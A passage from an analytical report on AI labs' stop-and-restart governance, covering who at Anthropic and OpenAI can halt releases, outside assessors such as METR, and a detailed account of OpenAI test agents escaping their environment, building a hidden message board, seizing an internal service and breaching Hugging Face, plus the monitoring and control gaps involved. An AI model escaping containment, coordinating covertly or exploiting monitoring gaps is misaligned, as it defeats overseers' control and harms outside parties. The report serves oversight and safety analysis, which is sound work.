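| GPT-6 Astra (August to September 2026) | Critical in cybersecurity | Days to the first pauses, 25 more to the designation | Some work paused, monitoring and security added | Released two days later, with the strongest cyber functions restricted |
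| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Worse on honesty and on staying within its task | Unknown | Release cancelled | OpenAI released a later model after 50 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Critical in cybersecurity, High in two other areas | Unknown | Safeguards required | Released |

The table leaves out Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company said it had met through its overall progress rather than one model.

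In all five cases that involved a capability threshold, the company released the model. None of the cases led to an indefinite stop, and only Astra led to a publicly known pause in development. The record so far fits two explanations. The companies may have built adequate safeguards each time, in which case the rules worked as intended and a longer stop would have achieved little. Or they may judge their own safeguards adequate whenever they want to release a model.

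Five cases are also too few to show that a company would never withhold a model. If *p* is the chance that a crossing leads a company to withhold the model, five releases in a row would happen 5% of the time when:

(1 − *p*)^5 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.45

A true rate as high as 45% is therefore compatible with the record at 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful because four of them come from one company. It also assumes that the known cases are typical of all crossings.

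The known cases probably aren't representative, because most of them became public when the company announced a product. If a developer quietly abandoned a dangerous model, or retrained it until its scores fell, outsiders might never learn of it, and stops would look rarer than they are. Near crossings are just as hard to see, because a company has little reason to announce that a model scored just below a threshold, or that it might have crossed it with a larger computing budget. Such omissions would make the thresholds look safer than they are.

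Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public through the press. Ray notes that OpenAI confirmed it after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it, although Jain had given the newspaper an interview.

Outsiders can't measure the delays well. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but its announcement didn't give an original launch date to compare with 3 September. Outsiders also can't tell how long Astra had been able to carry out such attacks before the tests in early August. If it gained the ability weeks earlier, staff were working with a Critical model under weaker controls in the meantime.

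The ratings also can't be compared between companies. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually full disclosure about Astra, including facts against its own interest, but points out that OpenAI defined the Critical threshold and carried out the assessment itself. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the rating corresponds to another developer's. The institute proposes a register of models that have crossed significant thresholds, listing the tests behind each classification and the safeguards required. The register would also reveal near crossings only if developers entered every model they test, including those they never release.

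## Who decides to stop, and who checks the decision?

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has the largest say in whether to stop. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with one designated employee. OpenAI's chief executive consults an advisory group but can decide without it. Directors can overrule these decisions in some cases. Outside assessors gained better access to both companies in late 2026 but still can't block a release.

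### Six decisions that need an owner

A stop involves at least six decisions: declaring that a model has met a threshold, stopping the activity, accepting the residual risk if the activity goes ahead, granting any exception, approving a restart, and changing the rule. If a policy names an owner for only one of these, people can use the others to bypass that owner. An executive who lacks the authority to accept a risk might instead declare that the model hasn't met the threshold, or rewrite the threshold.

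The decisions also call for different knowledge. The engineers who ran the tests can best judge whether a model met a threshold, but they have no special claim to decide how much risk the public should bear.

Whoever gains from continuing shouldn't be able to approve it alone, because that person usually bears little of the harm. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 million but has a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs the company $100 million and other people $900 million:

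expected loss to the company = 2% × $100 million = $2 million

expected loss to everyone = 2% × $1 billion = $20 million

A release can be profitable for the company and harmful overall, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may bear none of that harm. Even an honest manager can decide badly, because people tend to accept a welcome test result at once and ask for a second test when the result is unwelcome. The manager should still take part in the decision, because managers know what a stop would cost and which customers it would hurt.

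A stop should need less authority than a restart. Suppose three people watch a test run, and each has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger. If any one of them may stop the run, a dangerous run continues only when all three miss the danger:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

Suppose three people each independently recognize a dangerous run 60% of the time. If any one of them can stop a run, they stop about 94% of dangerous runs. If all three must agree, they stop only 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). For restarts, requiring all three to agree is safer. With the same 60% detection rate, a dangerous restart goes ahead 6.4% of the time if all three must approve it, but 78% of the time if any one of them can approve it alone.

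Letting any one of three people stop a run causes more false alarms than leaving the decision to one person. If each wrongly sees danger in 5% of safe runs, together they will stop 14% of them. That is tolerable for a test run, which someone can resume the next morning, but not for a service that hospitals rely on, so the authority needed for a stop should rise with the disruption it causes. The 14% figure assumes that the three judge independently, but people who report to the same impatient manager may tend to make the same decision.

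The decision to stop may fall to whoever is on call, as it did at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, in the tests that breached Hugging Face. That person needs written permission to stop a run without first finding a manager. The stop should also last until the person responsible for restarting the run decides, because if it lapses overnight, the run can restart just because a manager was too busy to review it.

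### Who owns them at Anthropic and OpenAI

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring a threshold met | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, when they approve a Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group, subject to the chief executive's final decision |
| Stopping or going ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone the chief executive designates; the Board can reverse it |
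| Accepting residual risk | The same two, plus the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or designated person |
| Granting an exception | No separate owner | No separate owner |
| Approving a restart | No separate owner | No separate owner |
| Changing the rule | The same two propose, and the Board approves after consulting the Trust | The advisory group recommends, and the chief executive or designated person decides |

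Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. They tell the Board and the Trust afterwards, and do not need the Board's approval unless marginal risk plays a major role.

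If both executives must approve, the Responsible Scaling Officer can block a release that the chief executive wants. But the officer is an employee, and the policy provides no fixed term, no protection from removal and no procedure for settling a disagreement with the chief executive. The same officer interprets the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. One check is that at least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, which gives well-informed people a chance to spot a weak argument.

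At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and recommends what to do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designated person appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may approve or reject its advice. The framework also says the group cannot delay a decision by withholding its recommendation.

The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision. The power to reverse a decision is weaker than a requirement to approve it, because a release goes ahead if the directors are slow, busy or badly informed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that it had reached the Critical threshold. The directors may have known much earlier, but if they learned of it from the announcement, they had two days to object before the release.

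The two companies differ most in who can change the rule. Anthropic's Board must approve any change to its policy, whereas the person who makes OpenAI's release decisions can also amend the Preparedness Framework, unless the Board steps in. OpenAI has a more formal process for updating its legal framework. Its lawyers manage the updates, and the company presents material ones to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight" rather than approval.

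The independence of OpenAI's directors from the company is disputed. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the company's board. One of them, Paul Christiano, has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general required the Foundation to add one such director within a year.

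Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that after OpenAI's restructuring the nonprofit kept full control only over safety and security decisions. It argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for how OpenAI supervised its models before the Hugging Face breach and how quickly it resumed work afterwards. Both sources are hostile to OpenAI, but the overlap between the boards would matter even if every director were scrupulous, because nine of the eleven people who could reverse a release also have a duty to the business that profits from it.

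Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, one team wrote the safety case and a different internal body judged it.

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 offer general guidance for other organisations. The NIST framework's govern function recommends that organisations document who is responsible for what and that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. NIST also recommends that people other than a system's front-line developers help assess it, and that somebody be clearly responsible for switching it off. ISO/IEC 42001 requires management to assign roles and authority, designated managers to approve any residual risk, and the organisation to have a process for reporting concerns. A company could probably follow both and still let one executive make all six decisions, so it has to divide them among different people itself.

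### What happens when staff disagree

Employees often learn of a broken rule before directors do. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of its policy anonymously or by name, and they can choose who receives the report. The options include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, one recipient must be a Board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the Board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

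OpenAI's staff can raise concerns about breaches of the Preparedness Framework under a separate company policy, and can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Whistleblower laws give some employees further protection. None of these measures lets an employee delay a release. A report leads to an investigation, but the release may go ahead in the meantime.

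In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely safety staff may talk to outsiders. On 1 October the company said that three safety researchers it had dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had broken its protocols for handling sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported. The three answered a week later in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, lists the addressees as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The first two are the bodies that are supposed to check OpenAI's safety decisions.

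*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, contains both accounts. Korbak said the reason given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI models and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed the company had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

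OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the three had shared.

Without that detail, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule and the dismissals may still have frightened their colleagues. The case also shows a gap in the usual protections. A complaints channel covers an employee who reports a breach to the company, but this dispute was over what safety staff may tell an outside evaluator as part of their work. A company that invites outside evaluators could give its staff a written list of what they may share, and name someone who must settle doubtful cases within a day.

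### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Trust can each decide alone that the missing information is important enough to require a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They may criticise the company publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

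The timing limits what an outside review can prevent. Anthropic must give reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments can arrive as late as 37 days after the directors receive the report, when the two executives have already made their decision. Anthropic hopes that the outside review will eventually be finished before the directors' own.

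METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This finding did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

METR's October 2026 review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The previous report's rating was "very low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic supported the low rating with eight claims, including that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

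Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

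That makes the agreement weaker than it sounds. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the next model may not be safe. By 9 November Anthropic was already assessing a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and its comments led only to small changes that did not affect the conclusions.

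METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In response, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore got a better-informed verdict than in the misalignment review, but had to take more of it on trust.

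### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access" and urged other developers to do the same. From 15 October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic provided them with office space and company computers, and gave up any veto over publishing the METR team's risk analysis.

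OpenAI had kept more control. METR (2026) disclosed that when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, the company's communications and legal team had to approve the published results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then matched Amodei's promise on 12 September. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's principles for assessors, which included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publishing their findings. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to defend when the finding is that a model already in use behaves badly, because users can't protect themselves from a problem they don't know about.

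On 16 November OpenAI announced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the team will also study whether training rewards such behaviour and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

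Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell assessors what the assessors have missed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, an employee might hesitate to start a conversation that the company will hear about.

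OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least give its findings less weight where its access was limited.

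### Who can block a decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can block a release. The policy also lets the Board and the Trust block one if marginal risk plays a major role. At OpenAI, the chief executive can block a release and the Board can reverse one. The advisory group can only make recommendations, staff can only report breaches, and outside assessors can only comment.

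*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that comment is not enough. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Gyges points out that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

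Assessors lack power, as the objection says, but they can inform people who have it. NPR reported that METR's November assessment of Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that build their successors. Directors who rarely see a model's test results themselves can also use an assessor's opinion to question an executive's.

Assessors often have nothing definite to check. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Under these conditions, an assessor with the power to reject safeguards as inadequate would only replace the company's judgement with its own.

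A narrower veto would avoid much of this. For example, a developer could agree to resume the affected work after an incident only once an outside assessor confirmed that the developer had met a restart condition written in advance, such as its monitors catching at least 95% of a fixed set of staged attacks. The assessor would be checking a fact, and the rest of the company's work could continue. A small assessment team might be slow, so the agreement could send the decision to the Board if the assessor had not answered within ten days. The developer could still choose a lenient assessor, so someone other than the chief executive should have to approve that choice, as the Trust does for Anthropic's outside reviewers.

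## Why did early warnings not stop the OpenAI tests that breached Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous six weeks. The tests continued because none of OpenAI's published rules clearly required a stop when a model crossed a boundary, and because the leaders who handled the last warning did not know what colleagues had seen earlier. OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests in early July but repaired the damage and resumed them within two days.

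### Three warnings in six weeks

Most of what outsiders know comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August: the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where separate agents left each other notes, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's research environment should have prevented both. One team knew of the problem from then on, but OpenAI has not said whom that team told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is less accurate in concluding that the company "knew".

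Neither of OpenAI's frameworks clearly required a stop at this point. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for a model at the Critical threshold, and nobody had classified the research model as Critical. It lists undermining safeguards as a research category but sets no threshold for it. OpenAI's legal framework covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get round human oversight, a risk close to what the team had seen. But the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and that framework's clearest requirement to stop applies to deployment.

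The second warning came on 27 June, when a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. They found the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI's report does not explain why the early warnings did not stop the tests. Suspicious activity may have looked normal because ExploitGym is supposed to make models attack software. But the agents were supposed to attack only their assigned targets, and the responders had found them elsewhere. The staff may also have been overloaded. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often runs many evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with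 the data, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

Even a small chance of an escape would have justified a pause. Suppose that pausing one run for a day costs $20,000, and that an escape into another company's systems costs $10 million. A pause pays if the chance that it prevents an escape is greater than:

$20,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.002, or one in 500

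These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds unless pausing a single run is very costly or the danger is very unlikely.

The on-call staff also did not know how much had already gone wrong. Agents had gained administrator access to a shared internal service the day before, but responders discovered this only on 5 July. Pausing the run on 27 June would have given the staff time to look. The evidence that would justify a stop often comes from the investigation that follows it, so a rule that requires the evidence first will tend to lead to stops that come too late.

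The third warning was too disruptive to ignore. The agents' activity overloaded the shared service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about a flaw that the agents had exploited. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

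The people leading the response did not know at the time that the message board existed, or why communication between the agents mattered. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had found it again on 27 June. By 5 July, different people at OpenAI knew that agents were communicating without permission, that some had reached the internet and that some had taken control of an internal service. Any one of these facts could be mistaken for an isolated fault, and the people leading the response did not know all three, which together suggested that the agents would keep looking for ways out.

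### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI closed the routes it had found before it resumed the tests, which was a restart condition of a sort, but this did not remove the cause. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again by another route, and they soon rebuilt the message board. OpenAI's timeline also includes three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, after the service came back online. If anyone had reviewed those attempts, they would have had a reason to delay the restart.

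An anonymous employee told *TIME*, as quoted by The Decoder, that models had broken out of test environments before and that "we always try to patch them". The employee added that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. If so, fixing the known faults can't be the only condition for a restart, and staff also need evidence about the faults they haven't found.

One way to estimate how often a model escapes is to run it in a sealed copy of the environment, with no real connection to the outside, and count the escapes. By the rule of three, about 300 runs without an escape would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs lead to one. That figure would still overstate the safety of the real tests, because the rule assumes that the runs are independent. OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, so a single escape in hundreds of runs could give many other agents a way out.

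The events of early July also bore on the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in commercial software, which is part of what that threshold describes. Reaching it takes much more than one flaw, because a model must succeed against many well-protected systems. But OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out, so by 6 July somebody should at least have asked whether OpenAI could still rule it out. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the breach itself as a sign of Critical capability. OpenAI applied that label only to a later model, Astra.

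OpenAI ran ExploitGym, with some safeguards turned off, to find out how capable its models were. If a capability threshold requires strong containment only after a test has shown that a model is dangerous, the test itself runs under weaker containment. A developer can avoid this by containing each new model as though it had already crossed the next threshold, then relaxing the controls if the results allow.

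In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Detection and the first stops

The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown autonomous agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

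On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its own network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and this time acted on suspicion, starting to stop the active runs before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found credentials belonging to Hugging Face, contacted the company, and learned that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

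The disclosure came two days after the alert, but ten days after agents first entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's alerts concerned its own network, and Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did.

Stopping everything took much longer than deciding to stop. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models. On 25 July, the company ended all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. A company can't be sure it has stopped every running copy of a model unless it can list them all, and on 29 July OpenAI shut down one more saved version from the same family, which staff had missed.

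The Decoder reports that OpenAI stopped a different model, used inside the company, the day before the Hugging Face incident became public. That model had also escaped its test environment. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of most coding agents that its staff used, but did not run those monitors on the tests behind the breach. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that OpenAI could stop an agent when it monitored the right activity.

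OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). This was circular again, because the amount of monitoring depended on an estimate that the test was supposed to check.

### The pause in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

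OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, have testers attack them, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer and was still on hold on 26 August. Meanwhile, OpenAI used smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the breach and the early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical threshold, so outsiders can't tell how long the company would have paused for the breach alone.

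Some conditions for resuming work were clearer than others. Most research could resume on the same terms as the Astra projects, once it had moved into an environment that met the new requirements, and staff can check whether an environment meets them. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", but it did not publish how much evidence or what kind, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same results met that condition.

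In the technical report, OpenAI promised to change how it handles such incidents. It was developing severity levels, each with a required response. Behaviour that may call for escalation includes trying to get round a boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission, and defeating another company's security. In training, the most serious misalignment would require immediate containment, and less serious cases would require a correction during the run or before the next one. Under this scheme, the late-May observation would have counted as a trigger on two grounds.

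OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. This addresses a weakness that the 27 June decision exposed. The report describes what the on-call staff "advised", but does not make clear who made the decision, or whether anybody consciously did. OpenAI has not published which people or roles hold these powers.

As part of its response, OpenAI is now training models to recognise a broken or impossible task and to stop or ask for help. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents that drove the breach also used an unusually large amount of reasoning.

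A company could also end a run after a fixed amount of computation, but a low limit can make a model look less capable than it is, which conflicts with the purpose of the test. A higher limit gives a stuck agent more time to try something dangerous, so a developer that wants the more accurate measurement needs stronger containment for long runs than for short ones.

### The 30-minute rule and its cost

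The safety, security and research teams now receive the most severe monitoring alerts at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the same rule as for Astra.

On 27 June, the responders confirmed that the activity was real, and the on-call staff then judged that it could continue. For the most severe alerts, the new rule requires a pause if the alert is true, even if the staff think the activity is tolerable.

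Whether the rule is workable depends on how often the monitors raise false alerts. Suppose they check 10,000 runs a day and raise a false top-level alert on 0.1% of them. Staff would receive 10 false alerts a day and, at up to 30 minutes each, would spend up to five hours examining them. At a rate of 1%, the 100 false alerts would take up to 50 hours, more than two teams working day and night could handle. Staff would then either pause a lot of harmless work or start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

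An agent can take more than one unauthorised step in 30 minutes. By OpenAI's timeline, two successive steps on 26 June were only 13 minutes apart. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and teams then have another 30 minutes to respond. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could continue for an hour. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responded to an alert.

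The monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers, though the cost varies widely between types of work. The Next Web called this "a fifth of the machine", which would be true only if the monitors covered everything the company's computers did. If the monitored work used 40% of the computers, monitoring would add the equivalent of another 8%:

40% × 20% = 8%

A pause can easily cost more. If a company halts some work for two weeks, it forgoes as much computing time as it would spend on monitoring the same work for ten:

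2 weeks ÷ 0.2 = 10 weeks

The comparison is rough, because OpenAI could use the paused computers for something else and had other reasons to pause. Still, it suggests that cost was a poor reason to leave the tests unmonitored.

OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate warrants caution because, while investigating, the company used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour. If the present system includes those improvements, this breach would be easier to detect than a new kind of incident. The models had also written openly about their attempts at deception, which may have made them easier to catch. Pachocki has acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost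 on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI had already received warnings more than a day before the breach. The internal team's observation came about six weeks before, the June alert 14 days before, and the July outage about a week before. An alert one day ahead would have helped only if staff had stopped the run when they received it. The 30-minute rule therefore seems more important than the extra monitoring, although the rule can't work without alerts.

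### New stops from September to November

On 28 September, OpenAI called for safety documentation before frontier training continues. It was already implementing its own guidelines and expected to revise them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the process.

The training team sets out why the run is safe, covering the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must answer the report. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

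The vetoes make it easier to stop a run than to approve one, but they are less independent than they look because research leaders benefit when a run succeeds. OpenAI tries to counter this by holding the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. That could make them more careful, but it could also discourage them from declaring an incident unless the reviews reward people who report problems early.

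Two of the guidelines call for pausing training without a new debate about the risk. Under the first, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert about it within a set time. Under the second, staff who discover something that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, should immediately start a prepared plan to pause all related training. The second rule fits the events of late May well, because a safety case for those runs would have had to claim that the agents could not reach the internet, and the internal team had seen that they could.

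The guidelines apply less clearly to the July breach, because it occurred during tests, not training. A rule requiring documentation before training continues might have stopped the earlier runs in which the bad habits developed, but it would not necessarily have stopped a separate test of the finished model. A company that adopts such a rule should apply it to any run in which a capable model can use tools.

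凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, said on 29 September that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its newest models after growing reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. This may have been a second pause, or the report may have been describing the August one late. The report did not say how long the pause would last or under what conditions training would restart.

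In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

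日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes two new ways OpenAI can stop a model. OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access, and the work stops automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research work in general, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do, which could take an hour under the August targets. If the fast stop reaches every copy, it addresses the problem OpenAI had in late July, when it needed days to shut down one family of models. The automatic stop saves more time because nobody has to make a decision.

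### Would the new rules have stopped the tests?

The table applies the rules that OpenAI has described since August to the warnings it received before the breach.

| Warning | New rule that bears on it | Would it have required a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: agents reach the internet without permission | Automatic stop when monitoring detects a model online | Yes, if the monitoring detected the connection |
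| 27 June: staff trace an alert to a test run | Pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Yes, if the alert counted as most severe |
| 5 July: agents have taken over an internal service | Checks on each type of work and a named person to approve the restart | Probably a longer stop, but the standard for restarting is unclear |

The first rule is the strongest because it depends only on whether a model reached the internet, so staff don't need to judge the model's capabilities or intentions. But in May the agents connected through internal services that had legitimate access, and a monitor that watched only for direct connections might have missed them.

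Whether the 30-minute rule would have applied to the June alert depends on how staff would have classified it. The rule covers likely breaches of a "critical security boundary", and the staff who thought the run could continue might also have given the alert a lower rating. OpenAI could prevent this by listing events that always receive the highest rating, such as any activity by an agent outside its assigned targets.

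The automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts would have made no difference on 27 June, because the responders acknowledged and investigated the alert, and the problem was a responder's judgement.

In early July, staff needed a stricter rule for restarting the tests. For example, the rule could have required a person outside the testing team to first read every related alert from the previous 60 days and confirm that monitoring was running. That person would have found the June alert and, through it, the message board. They would have found the May observation only if OpenAI had kept a shared log and the internal team had recorded it there.

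### What OpenAI has left unexplained

Demands for more information began soon after the first disclosure. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, who wanted far more detail about the incident and about how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted 13 points he thought OpenAI should explore.

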